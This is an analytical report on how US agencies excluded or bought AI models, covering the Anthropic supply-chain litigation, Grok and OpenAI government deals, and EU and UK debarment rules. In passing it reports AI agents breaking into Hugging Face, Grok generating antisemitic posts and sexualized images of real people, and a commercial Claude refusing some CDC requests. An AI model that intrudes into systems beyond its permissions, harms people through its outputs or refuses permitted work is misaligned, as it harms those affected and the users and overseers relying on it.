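The two rulings differ partly because Congress wrote two different laws. Section 3252 concerns "an adversary" who may "otherwise subvert" a system. Section 4713, passed in 2018, covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" one. The change to "any person" widens who can pose a risk but does not settle which acts count. The change to "manipulate" probably helped the department more, because a company can control how its product works without subverting anything. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions about section 3252, so both rulings could be right about the statutes.

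The judges also drew different conclusions from much the same technical evidence, including Anthropic's evidence that it could not access a deployed model. Judge Lin thought this removed the danger, because the department could test each new version and decline to install it. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the department could not realistically decline updates for long. The stronger point in the department's favor is that tests can miss behavior that appears only in unusual conditions. However, the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. At the May hearing Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and that description fits the models of every large AI developer.

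The two courts also treated Claude's refusals differently. In 2025, a commercial version of the model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem and that nothing suggested the agency blamed it for malice or carelessness. The D.C. Circuit counted refusals of government users' requests as part of the evidence that the company's restrictions could affect a mission.

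The difference between the two statutes cannot explain why the courts disagreed about the Constitution. On free speech, the timing fits the majority's account, since the department acted when its deadline passed. But Amodei refused the term and criticized it in the same public statement, so the timing cannot show whether the refusal or the criticism provoked the response. Michael's memo is better evidence for Judge Lin's view, because a decision based only on the contract would not have needed a complaint about the press. The actions before her were also much broader than the one before the D.C. Circuit. A ban covering every federal agency and all private business with defense firms looks more like punishment than does the department's removal of one product from its own supply chain.

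On due process, the majority accepted that the matter was urgent, although Judge Lin had found no such urgency. Anthropic had pointed out that the department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while contractors had to stop. A phased withdrawal may be the safest way to replace software during a conflict, but it makes it harder to explain why the company could not have had a week to reply. The ruling is also in tension with *Hesai*, in which the same court had insisted, five weeks earlier, that a company get a chance to respond before its designation became final.

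### What happened to contractors that had built on Claude?

Many contractors began looking for alternatives before any court had ruled. Anthropic told the California court that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with doubts about continuing. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its non-defense work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it half to all of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. These are a litigant's own forecasts, but the government did not rebut them.

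In practice, the ban's scope was hard to work out. The chief information officer's memo applied it to all present and future contracts with defense companies. Trade associations told the court that their members faced "a compliance crisis" over products containing work done with Anthropic's help, and that some would have to redesign what they sold to the government.

Justice Department lawyers later narrowed the section 3252 designation considerably. According to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they made three concessions:

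- The designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular project for the department.
- Contractors could use Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies.
- A contractor could even use Claude, under a general license, to write software for a national security system, unless the department separately told it not to.

Contractors could not rely on these statements for long, because they concerned the section 3252 designation, which the judge has since set aside. The section 4713 exclusion remains, and the department can use it to bar subcontracts in which Anthropic helps to perform the department's work. The D.C. Circuit approved a complete break with Anthropic because sorting acceptable uses from unacceptable ones would take too long. A cautious contractor would therefore keep Claude out of anything it delivers to the department, and ask in writing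 before using Claude as a programming tool on the same project.

Unlike most suspensions, this kind of exclusion also covers models built into a contractor's software. But it puts much of the cost on firms that did nothing wrong and chose a model the department had cleared for sensitive work.

### Where do the cases stand?

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. The company also says the decision conflicts with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit rulings. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes Anthropic's warning that American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

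On November 20, before the full court had decided whether to take the case, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but Henderson's dissent and the conflict with the California ruling give the judges good reasons to take the case.

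The government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The government would also have to appeal the August decision to undo it. The D.C. Circuit case had not settled by mid-November, when the Clearinghouse still listed it as ongoing.

### What if the reason were a documented harm?

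Supply chain powers would be a poor fit for most of the harms that AI models have caused. Under section 3252, the department would have to identify an adversary. Section 4713 is broader, but an agency must still show a risk that someone will manipulate its technology to spy on it, disrupt it or deny its use. Grok's sexualized images hurt people on a social network but did not threaten any government system. The Hugging Face attack fits better, because an agency running similar agents could suffer a similar escape. Yet nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack, and even the majority's broad definition of "manipulate" seems to require a person deliberately controlling the product.

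The majority's reading applies much more easily to a safeguard. Suppose a developer learned that its model had helped someone plan an attack and trained the next version to refuse such requests. If the department wanted that function for lawful missions, the developer would have restricted a product to deny its use. Responding to a documented harm could then increase the developer's risk of exclusion, while a company that left the dangerous function in place would face no such risk under section 4713.

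An agency with a real safety case would do better to use suspension or debarment, and the two rulings suggest it should gather its evidence before anyone announces the result. In Anthropic's case, the supporting memo came three days after the president's post. The D.C. Circuit still upheld the exclusion, but it was deferring to the military on national security during a conflict. A civilian official who excluded a chatbot maker over harm to the public could not count on the same deference, but might well start with better evidence, such as the transcripts and outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

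Early notice would help the official too, because the developer can quickly correct a mistaken belief about whether the version agencies use has the same fault as the version that caused the harm.

The remedy should also be no broader than the danger requires. The government could not defend Hegseth's ban on all dealings with Anthropic, and Judge Lin saw the breadth of the measures as a sign that they were meant to punish. An exclusion limited to the faulty product line would be easier to defend and less disruptive for contractors that had built on the company's other products.

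Finally, officials should keep the company's opinions out of the record supporting an exclusion. Both courts agreed that the First Amendment protects advocacy on AI safety, and they disagreed only about whether the company's advocacy had caused its exclusion. A debarring official with a documented incident can avoid that dispute by citing the incident and the company's response to it.

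## Why have agencies treated the same AI vendor differently?

Each federal agency decides for itself which AI models to buy and use, and only a formal suspension or debarment would bind them all. In February 2026, GSA was offering Grok to every agency for 42 cents while keeping it out of GSA's own chatbot service because of safety concerns. In April, the National Security Agency (NSA), which belongs to the Department of War, was reportedly starting to use an Anthropic model while the department was in court defending its exclusion of the company. The treatment differs partly because agencies use the models for different things, and probably also because of politics and low prices.

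### How did Grok get into government?

The Pentagon's AI office, which later gave xAI an award, declined to pursue any use of Grok during the Biden administration, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), which relies largely on unnamed officials. The office's staff found it hard to trace the data xAI had used for training, thought the model's guardrails were weak, and believed xAI had done too little to find flaws by attacking its own model. In November 2024, a classified NSA review found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with Claude, and the findings deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok.

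In July 2025 the same office gave awards to four companies, including xAI. Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter to Hegseth (Warren, 2026) cites an NBC News report in which a former defense employee called xAI a late addition. Nobody has explained publicly whether xAI had fixed the earlier problems or the office had changed its standards. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the Pentagon allowed for the awards, and that none of the four companies' models would be likely to meet the usual standards for critical military systems.

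Warren had already complained about the award in September 2025, according to DefenseScoop. MeriTalk reports that she thought it raised "unique concerns", partly because Musk might have benefited from Pentagon data he could see while running the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting effort.

GSA, by contrast, seemed to be moving away from xAI that summer. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* describes a deal that was well advanced. GSA staff met xAI on June 4, and a service agreement on the website of Carahsoft, a large government reseller, carried the words "GSA Approved 6.26.25". Grok posted its praise of Hitler in July. By mid-August, Carahsoft's site no longer listed xAI's federal products, and GSA had launched USAi, a service that lets federal employees try different models, without Grok. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced government-wide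 deals with GSA by then, but xAI had not.

Two sources told the magazine Wired that the antisemitic posts had ended the xAI deal. GSA did not confirm this. It said that a model's absence was not "exclusion or a final determination", and its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, said his team would test Grok 3 and Grok 4 together and take the results to a safety board. GSA may also have had political reasons to hold back, because Musk had fallen out publicly with President Trump that summer.

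The pause was short. Particle.news' *White House Pushes GSA to Restore Grok for Federal Use*, summarizing a later Wired report, says GSA's leaders emailed staff that the White House wanted Grok back on the Federal Supply Schedules "ASAP". Grok 3 and Grok 4 then appeared in GSA's online store after a change to Carahsoft's contract. According to the summary, their listing followed internal reviews, so the email shows White House pressure but not that anyone overruled the reviewers.

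On September 25, 2025, GSA announced its OneGov agreement for Grok. Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025) notes that the 18-month agreement, which was to run until March 2027, was the longest OneGov AI deal at the time. It covered Grok 4 and a faster version, and xAI promised to provide engineers to help agencies install them.

### What did the coalition ask the budget office to do?

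Public Citizen and its allies wrote to OMB three times, each time asking it to stop agencies from using Grok. They did not ask for xAI's suspension or debarment in any of the letters.

The first letter, dated August 28, 2025, came before the OneGov deal. In Public Citizen's *Coalition Urges OMB to Block Federal Adoption of xAI’s Grok*, the groups cited Grok outputs that claimed a "white genocide" in South Africa and questioned the Holocaust death toll, as well as its nonconsensual sexual images. They also noted that no agency had published an evaluation of the model. On October 29 they wrote again, asking OMB to suspend the OneGov deployment, publish any safety tests and explain how the contract fitted the administration's rules.

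Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told senators on September 10 that the consequences of selling the government a model that was not "truth seeking and accurate" were "pretty harsh". When Senator Jacky Rosen gave him examples of Grok's antisemitism, he agreed that they were the kind of behavior the president's order on "woke AI" was meant to avoid. GSA announced the xAI deal 15 days later. Kratsios was reacting to posts on X and had not assessed the version that agencies would buy, so Public Citizen went too far when it called his answers an official acknowledgment that Grok violated the order. But his testimony did make it harder for the administration to say that such posts were irrelevant.

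Public Citizen's *Third Letter Sent to OMB Urging the Suspension and Removal of Grok* followed the sexualized images of women and children. In it, the groups added a request for a formal investigation into whether agencies had done the required risk assessments, and asked for the legal basis for keeping Grok available. They sent copies to the Federal Trade Commission, the Government Accountability Office and the oversight committees of both houses of Congress.

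The letters overstate OMB's rules. They treat M-25-21 as requiring every agency to stop using a model whose risks it cannot reduce, but that duty applies only to high-impact uses, and including a model in a price list does not count as using it. The requests for test results were much easier to justify, because an agency deciding whether to adopt Grok would have wanted to see what GSA had found.

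Neither of the follow-up letters mentions a reply from OMB, and the third letter criticizes OMB for not yet having told agencies to remove Grok. The officials who responded to reporters were from GSA and the Pentagon, and they discussed their own agencies' decisions.

### Grok after the sexualized images

In January 2026, shortly after the images spread, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would add Grok to its networks. Branch describes a plan in which leading AI models would run on "every unclassified and classified network" and the department would make "all appropriate data" available to them. On February 23, Axios reported a deal to use Grok on classified systems, and Warren asked for a copy of the deal the next month.

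Branch (2026), in *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*, reports that the Energy Department was already piloting Grok at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons, to answer questions, summarize material and draft documents. The department's own inventory still listed the testing and impact assessment as "in-progress". This was not necessarily a breach, because OMB's April deadline had not passed and small pilots can be exempt.

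A GSA team studying AI gave the agency's leaders a critical report on Grok. The report found that the model's failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that without extra safeguards Grok too readily did what users asked. Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* adds that officials thought Grok was open to manipulation. According to Futurism, the concerns reached GSA's administrator, Ed Forst. Around the same time, GSA staff were told to put xAI's logo on the USAi site. They did, but in late February it still offered only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

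Josh Gruenbaum, a senior GSA official, told The Wall Street Journal that the agency had rigorously evaluated xAI's models and followed its established procedures. At the Pentagon, the team under Matthew Johnson, then chief of responsible AI, had sent memos up the chain of command questioning whether xAI's Grok met the government's ethical standards. Johnson stepped down in February, and people familiar with the matter said he left partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. A Pentagon spokesman said the department was "excited" to have xAI on board.

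A senior Pentagon official said in March that the department had brought Grok in for classified use but had not yet switched it on, according to The Mainstream's *Warren questions Pentagon over xAI Grok access to classified systems*. Warren gave Hegseth until March 30 to say whether the department had made xAI address the concerns of the NSA, GSA and Johnson's team, and whether it had run its usual tests.

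The government has since used Grok in a public chatbot, America.gov, which launched on September 29, 2026, and answers questions using information from nearly 29,000 official websites. Joe Gebbia, the administration's chief design officer, told CNBC that the chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and on Grok, according to Blanco (2026), in *America.gov*. Stan (2026) reports in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* that the chatbot contradicted President Trump on its first day and then began avoiding political questions.

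### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

On September 10, 2026, GSA announced a new OneGov agreement with OpenAI, about seven weeks after the company disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and two weeks after it published its report on the attack. The agreement started on October 1 and lasts 27 months. Agencies pay half the usual usage charges, with no minimum order, and can buy directly, through resellers or through cloud marketplaces (Jamison, 2026, *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access*). The offer is open to federal agencies, courts, Congress, and state, local and tribal governments.

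OpenAI said that more than a million government employees already had ChatGPT and that the new deal extended access to about 23 million people. OpenAI also offered a discount on Daybreak, its cybersecurity platform. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) quotes Forst on efficiency and another GSA official on competition and value for taxpayers. Neither that report nor Jamison's mentions the attack or any review of whether OpenAI was a responsible supplier.

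GSA may still have considered it, since an agency can ask a company for test results without announcing the request. GSA's July rules on supplier risk gave its staff a basis for asking. But if they did ask, other agencies deciding whether to keep using ChatGPT could not learn GSA's conclusions from the announcement.

GSA could have defended signing the deal because agencies could not buy the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face, and California's allegations about OpenAI's candor were not yet public. But OpenAI's own report had already raised doubts about the company's internal controls, and neither point addresses those doubts.

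Meanwhile, the Department of War expanded its dealings with OpenAI. In February, Pentagon users could run OpenAI's models only in unclassified settings, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he was exploring classified work with the same safety limits Anthropic wanted. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. How far the deal kept those limits is disputed. In a leaked memo described in the California ruling, Amodei called the agreed safeguards "safety theater", but he was writing about a rival that had just replaced his company, Anthropic.

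### Who stopped using Claude, and who came back?

On February 27, 2026, the day of the president's order against Anthropic, GSA announced its support for him and removed Claude from USAi. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access, and State Department staff received a message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a pending request to use Claude. Over the following week, the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, issued stop-work orders, and the Department of Homeland Security set up firewall blocks.

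The agencies later told the court that this was internal IT housekeeping. Judge Lin disagreed, because one agency after another had said it was carrying out the president's order. In its August ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sorted the defendants as follows:

| Finding | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Issued final orders to stop using Claude | Treasury, State, Homeland Security, Energy, GSA, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, all following the president's order; the Department of War, following Hegseth's |
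| Took steps to comply, but no final order proved | Health and Human Services (HHS), Commerce, Veterans Affairs, the Securities and Exchange Commission and NASA |
| Took no relevant action | The Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve Board, the National Endowment for the Arts and the Executive Office of the President |

The difference between the first two groups may have meant little to employees. HHS sent an alert that it would disable Claude, and Veterans Affairs suspended access "until further guidance". In both cases the judge found only that the documents did not prove a final decision. The third group shows that a presidential post did not automatically lead every agency to act, though the ruling does not say whether those four agencies had been using Claude at all.

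The messages quoted in the ruling include no safety reason of the agency's own. Apart from the argument over usage limits, government customers had given Anthropic only positive feedback on Claude's performance before the dispute.

On March 26, Judge Lin blocked the president's order, so agencies could use Claude again but did not have to. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would make its new Mythos model available for defensive cybersecurity work. According to press reports in the court record, the NSA and NASA began deploying Mythos that month, while OMB worked on rules to let other agencies use it. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services weeks earlier.

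The NSA's reported use of Mythos is odder, because the Department of War's exclusion under section 4713 was still in force. The use may have been lawful, since the statute covers purchases and Anthropic told the court that it had put substantial resources into the security work at no cost to national security customers. But even if the NSA paid nothing, its use of the model is hard to reconcile with the department's claim that it could not trust Anthropic's models. A cautious official might reply that searching software for flaws is safer than running a military operation, because people can check the results before acting on them.

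Civilian agencies returned in large numbers. On October 27, about a month after the D.C. Circuit upheld the department's exclusion, GSA announced a bigger OneGov agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic reports in *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026) that weekly users of its government product had risen about eightfold since February and that use across federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year. These are the company's own figures, but they would be hard to reconcile with a lasting ban. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, describes Anthropic's relations outside the Pentagon as apparently solid, citing an award that HHS made without competition. HHS was one of the agencies that had moved to disable Claude in March.

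### How do the rules let agencies disagree?

For each award, contracting officers judge the responsibility only of the company that will hold the contract. When Grok returned to GSA's store in 2025, it did so through a change to the contract of Carahsoft, a reseller. GSA had good reason to ask whether the product was suitable, but the rules did not clearly require anyone to decide then whether xAI was an honest and competent company. An agency that later ordered Grok through that contract would have been buying from Carahsoft, which had done nothing wrong.

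A OneGov agreement sets the price and some terms but does not oblige any agency to buy. GSA can say that each buyer must assess its own use, but a small agency may reasonably take GSA's endorsement as a sign that someone has already done that assessment. FedScoop reported that the early deals seemed meant to push agencies to approve the models faster, and that GSA was considering quicker security reviews for participating companies.

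The main security review, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), checks whether a cloud service protects government data. The Pentagon has its own impact levels for the same purpose. A chatbot could pass both and still produce sexualized pictures of real people, because the reviewers check encryption, access controls and similar protections. Passing these reviews also doesn't guarantee that an agency may buy from the company. The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic from its purchases, but the company says some Claude models were still authorized in October 2026 for sensitive Pentagon data through Amazon's cloud.

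Agencies also use different versions of the same model. Anthropic's military customers ran Claude Gov, which has looser limits than the commercial product and a monitoring system that cannot intervene in what the model does. The commercial version refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. GSA's criticism of Grok applied to "unguarded configurations", so an agency that added its own filters could have had a better experience with the same model.

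A supply chain risk exclusion can apply to only one department, which is why GSA could offer Claude at a discount while the Department of War refused to buy it. Suspending or debarring Anthropic would have applied to both, unless an agency head found a compelling reason for an exception.

### Which agency would lead a case?

Because many agencies buy the same few models, several would have an interest in any case against an AI company. The Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee, made up of officials from across the executive branch, is meant to keep them from opening separate cases. The committee originated in a 1986 executive order, and a 2008 law gave it the job of settling which agency leads a case and coordinating the others.

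An official who is considering a case normally tells the other members. Agencies that have contracts with the company, or are investigating it themselves, can then ask to lead the case or share what they know. Neither the FAR nor the 2008 law specifies how to choose the lead agency. It could reasonably be the one with the most money at stake or the one that understands the misconduct best. EPA handled BP's case even though the military was a major buyer of BP's fuel.

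In a case against xAI, the choice of which agency handles it could decide the outcome. The Department of War has the largest announced award and has said publicly that it wants Grok. GSA has much less money at stake, but its staff wrote the critical safety report. The Energy Department would know how the model had performed at Livermore. In a case against OpenAI, Homeland Security might have a claim to handle it because of its expertise in cyberattacks, even if other departments spend more on ChatGPT.

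The committee cannot make an agency open a case, so it has nothing to coordinate if every interested agency prefers to keep buying. It also has no formal role when agencies adopt or drop a model without excluding the company, so nobody had to reconcile GSA's caution about Grok in USAi with the Pentagon's plans for Grok on its classified networks.

### Which differences make sense?

The dispute over military uses of Claude provides the strongest case for different treatment. A department that wants to use a model for any lawful operation has a reason to prefer a supplier that agrees to this, as xAI did. HHS does not need a model for autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's limits do not hinder its work. This difference would justify the Department of War in choosing another vendor and civilian agencies in staying with Claude, but it does not by itself justify calling Anthropic a security risk.

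Some uses of Grok make sense for similar reasons. Officials told The Wall Street Journal that it was good at imitating an adversary, which helps in war games. A model that refuses to play a hostile commander would be useless there. The same officials might sensibly keep Grok away from intelligence analysis, because recent tests found it more vulnerable than other models to "data poisoning", in which someone corrupts the data a model relies on.

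GSA's own inconsistency over Grok is harder to defend. USAi offers models to employees from many agencies who may have no training in the models' faults, so a strict standard makes sense there. But OneGov was designed to spread the same models across government. If GSA's staff thought Grok was unsafe for an experimental service, buyers needed to know that before they used it. GSA could have kept the contract and sent buyers the report.

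America.gov falls somewhere in between. A chatbot that draws its answers from official websites has fewer chances to go wrong than one that answers questions on any topic, and the government may have added filters. But members of the public use it without having chosen the model, and they may act on what it says about benefits or deadlines, which is a good reason to publish the tests.

### Politics, price and unfinished checks

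Politics best explains what happened to Claude on February 27. Agencies with very different needs dropped it within days, and several cited the president, who had attacked the company's supposed ideology in his post. This does not look like each agency discovering a fault in the product. HHS and NASA returned to Anthropic after the court intervened, which suggests that they had not lost confidence in its models.

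The evidence on Grok is more mixed. The White House's reported push to restore it in 2025 and the order to add xAI's logo to a site that did not offer its model both look like favors to a well-connected company. Yet Musk was on poor terms with the president at the time of the push, and the administration had a general policy of offering agencies as many models as possible. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* describes the critics as Democrats and left-leaning groups, which might have made officials more willing to dismiss them. A bipartisan group of House members had also complained about Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025.

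If officials had compared the companies by documented harm alone, Anthropic would not have been the company facing a government-wide ban. The other two had caused or would soon cause well-documented harm to outsiders, and both got long agreements afterward.

| OneGov agreement | Announced | Price to agencies | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | September 25, 2025 | 42 cents per agency | Grok's antisemitic posts in July |
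| OpenAI | September 10, 2026 | 50% off charges for use | Hugging Face attack in July |
| Anthropic | October 27, 2026 | 40% off charges for use | Appeals court upheld the Department of War's exclusion in September |

Price gave GSA a reason to keep all three vendors. GSA credits AI deals with about $1.4 billion of the nearly $1.7 billion that it says OneGov has saved, so dropping a vendor would undercut its main measure of success. Nearly free access also gets employees used to a product before anyone has to justify its cost, and an agency with thousands of regular users would find it expensive to switch products and awkward to stop using one. By the time the first deals ran out in 2026, agencies were worried about depending on promotional prices, and Wilkinson notes that the new charges are harder to predict because they rise with use.

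Unfinished checks are a more likely explanation than favoritism for some of the ways agencies handled Grok. The Energy Department seems to have started a pilot before finishing its assessment, which could have happened with any vendor. The Pentagon's case is more serious because specialists had sent written warnings to their superiors. Warren tried to find out whether the Pentagon acted on those warnings before switching Grok on, which would show whether it accepted a known risk or ignored one.

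The public record does not show whether GSA considered the risks of buying from OpenAI or neglected them. GSA may have studied the Hugging Face attack, decided that the products it was buying did not share the problem, and signed with good reason. It may also have renewed a popular deal before it expired without anyone asking about the attack. The record is also unclear on formal action against any of the three companies, because referrals and pre-notice letters normally stay private. A debarring official could have questioned xAI or OpenAI without other agencies' buyers or the public hearing of it.

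## How do other governments exclude suppliers for serious misconduct?

Public buyers in the European Union and the United Kingdom can exclude a supplier for professional misconduct. That ground could cover harm from an AI model more directly than any specific cause for exclusion on the US list. Australia's federal government has no central exclusion list, and California has only told its agencies to design checks for AI vendors. None of the four is known to have excluded an AI company over something its model did.

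### Grave professional misconduct in the European Union

Most public buyers in the EU follow Directive 2014/24, which each member state implements through its own law. Article 57 requires buyers to exclude a company if a court has convicted it of certain serious crimes, such as fraud, corruption or money laundering. It also lists optional grounds for exclusion, which a member state can make compulsory.

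One optional ground for exclusion is "grave professional misconduct" that makes the company's integrity questionable. The buyer must demonstrate the misconduct by appropriate means but does not need a conviction.

In *Forposta* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice explained what counts as grave professional misconduct. Polish law had required public buyers to exclude any company whose contract they had recently ended for reasons that were the company's fault. The Court held that professional misconduct covers any wrongful conduct that affects a company's professional credibility, and that it is normally grave only if it shows intent or fairly serious negligence. The buyer therefore had to examine what the company had done and could not rely on the terminated contract alone.

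*Generali-Providencia* (2014) shows that public buyers can exclude a supplier for misconduct unrelated to the tender. A Hungarian public buyer excluded an insurer that had been fined for breaking competition law, and the Court held that EU law allowed this. But a final court ruling had already established the offense, so the case gives less support to a buyer that relies on press reports about a chatbot.

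EU bodies apply a similar test to their own contracts. The declaration form in the European Economic and Social Committee's *Non-exclusion Document* covers wrongful conduct that shows intent or gross negligence, once a final judgment or administrative decision has established it. A regulator's final decision against a chatbot maker might be enough to exclude the company.

Under the *Forposta* test, a buyer could argue that xAI showed intent or serious negligence, because it had promoted Grok as permissive and received warnings before the sexualized images appeared. The case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack would rest on negligence. A European buyer might care less about whether OpenAI ignored or missed the warning signs California describes, since missing obvious signs can also be seriously negligent.

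Another optional ground covers significant or persistent failures in an earlier public contract, but only if they led to early termination, damages or a comparable sanction. If a hospital ended a chatbot contract early because the model gave patients dangerous advice, other buyers could use this ground to exclude the supplier. The ground would not cover harm to people on a social network.

#### Self-cleaning

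A company can avoid exclusion through "self-cleaning", which means proving that it is reliable despite its misconduct. It must pay or promise compensation for the damage, cooperate with investigators to explain the facts fully, and take technical, organizational and staffing measures to prevent further misconduct. If the buyer finds the evidence sufficient, it cannot exclude the company.

Compensation would be the hardest step for xAI, because the attorneys general counted tens of thousands of images and many of the people in them may not know the images exist. OpenAI would have to answer California's complaints about how candid it has been with investigators.

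A company may also have to cooperate with the buyer. In *Vossloh Laeis* (2018), the Court of Justice let a buyer ask a rail supplier for the competition authority's cartel decision against it. Exclusion on an optional ground can last at most three years from the relevant event, which the Court held was the authority's decision in that case, not the cartel itself. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, buyers could exclude a company until 2031 for a harm from 2025 that a regulator ruled on in 2028.

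#### Does one exclusion bind other buyers?

Article 57 leaves the decision to each buyer, so a Portuguese city could reject a company that a French ministry had just accepted. National law can go further. Sanchez-Graells, in *Collusion in procurement book launch, 10 Dec 2020*, describes a Spanish rule that automatically bans a company from public contracts after a ruling that it broke competition law. Spain's High Court accepted in 2019 that this would immediately limit the companies' access to tenders. The ban lasts no more than three years, so a company would probably serve all of it before the courts finally decided its appeal against the cartel ruling, even if it went on to win.

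#### The planned replacement

On September 9, 2026, the European Commission proposed a single regulation to replace this directive and two others. The European Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate it, according to Europalov's *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser (forslag 2026)* (2026), which reproduces the Commission's announcement. The European Parliament's legislative tracker entry, *Public Procurement Act* (2026), gives the end of 2027 as the target for an agreement. Clifford Chance's *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026) predicts 2028 at the earliest and reports that 17 member states would prefer a directive. The new rules would apply two years after entering into force, according to Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation*.

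An earlier draft leaked in July, and the adopted text may differ. The draft, which accompanies the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, keeps grave professional misconduct as an optional ground for exclusion but raises the maximum length from three years to five. It also makes exclusion mandatory for suppliers convicted of offenses involving child sexual abuse material.

Clifford Chance points out that companies could no longer use self-cleaning to avoid exclusion on a mandatory ground. If a court in a member state convicted an AI company of an offense that is a mandatory ground, over images its model had made, buyers would generally have to refuse the company for five years, however thoroughly it had reformed. That goes further than the US rules, under which an official can still decide that a convicted company is presently responsible.

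The proposal would also let buyers end a contract or exclude a supplier partway through it on security grounds. The leaked draft would require the buyer to first consider whether the step was proportionate and, in principle, hear from the supplier. The Department of War excluded Anthropic without such a hearing.

### The UK's central list

The UK brought in its own system on February 24, 2025, through the Procurement Act 2023. Hill Dickinson's *Procurement Act 2023 Update 6* (2024) explains that a mandatory ground makes a company an "excluded" supplier, which buyers must turn away, while a discretionary ground makes it "excludable". The mandatory grounds include convictions for fraud, bribery and corporate manslaughter.

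The Act makes professional misconduct that calls a supplier's integrity into question a discretionary ground for exclusion. This includes dishonesty, impropriety and serious breaches of ethical or professional standards that apply to the supplier. AI development has no licensing body like those for medicine or law, so a buyer might have to argue that a company's own safety commitments count as such standards. A lie to the public about safety tests would be easier to classify as misconduct, because the Act covers dishonesty explicitly.

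Poor performance is another discretionary ground for exclusion, and Hill Dickinson notes that a buyer can use it even if the supplier did not breach its contract. This could make it more useful than the EU's version for a model that usually works as promised but occasionally fails badly.

Even if a ground applies, a buyer can exclude the company only if the problem is continuing or likely to happen again. The buyer considers whether the company has taken the matter seriously, for example by paying compensation, and what it has done to prevent a repeat. This test is close to the American test of present responsibility, but it is part of the Act's definition of an excluded supplier.

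#### Who can put a company on the list?

After an investigation, a UK minister can add a company to a national, public debarment list. Moody (2025), in *Procurement Act 2023*, says the list is meant for more serious cases and that failing to cooperate with the investigation is a ground for exclusion. A listing can last up to five years, according to Ashurst's *Procurement Act 2023*. Local Government Lawyer's *Procurement Act 2023* quotes official guidance that calls debarment a "risk-based measure". As in the US, it is not meant as a punishment.

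The government's *Debarment List* explains that buyers must exclude companies listed on mandatory grounds but may choose whether to exclude those listed on discretionary grounds. Professional misconduct is a discretionary ground, so a minister could list an AI company for it and individual departments could still buy its models. They would at least have to decide knowing what the investigation had found.

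The UK's debarment list was empty in June 2025, four months after the powers to debar suppliers took effect. In February 2025, the Cabinet Office opened its first investigations, into seven organizations connected with the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people. It later paused them to avoid prejudicing the criminal investigation. A debarment investigation into an AI company might be delayed in the same way if the company were under criminal investigation, whereas a US official could suspend the company in the meantime.

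#### Challenging a listing

A company has eight working days to ask a court to suspend its listing, and 30 days to appeal. Addleshaw Goddard's *The Procurement Bill debarment regime*, written before the bill became law, warns that a company wrongly listed can recover only what it spent on bids it was shut out of. Those costs would be tiny compared with the value of a large AI contract. The government's *Guidance Debarment* says that if a listing rests on national security, the minister can ask for a closed procedure, in which the company leaves the courtroom while the court hears sensitive material.

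A listed company can also apply for removal, but the minister will consider the request only if circumstances have changed materially or there is significant new information. A developer could presumably cite a new model with independently tested safeguards. A new version alone should not be enough, because developers may release one every few months and the listing would then have little effect.

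### Did Australia stop buying from OpenAI?

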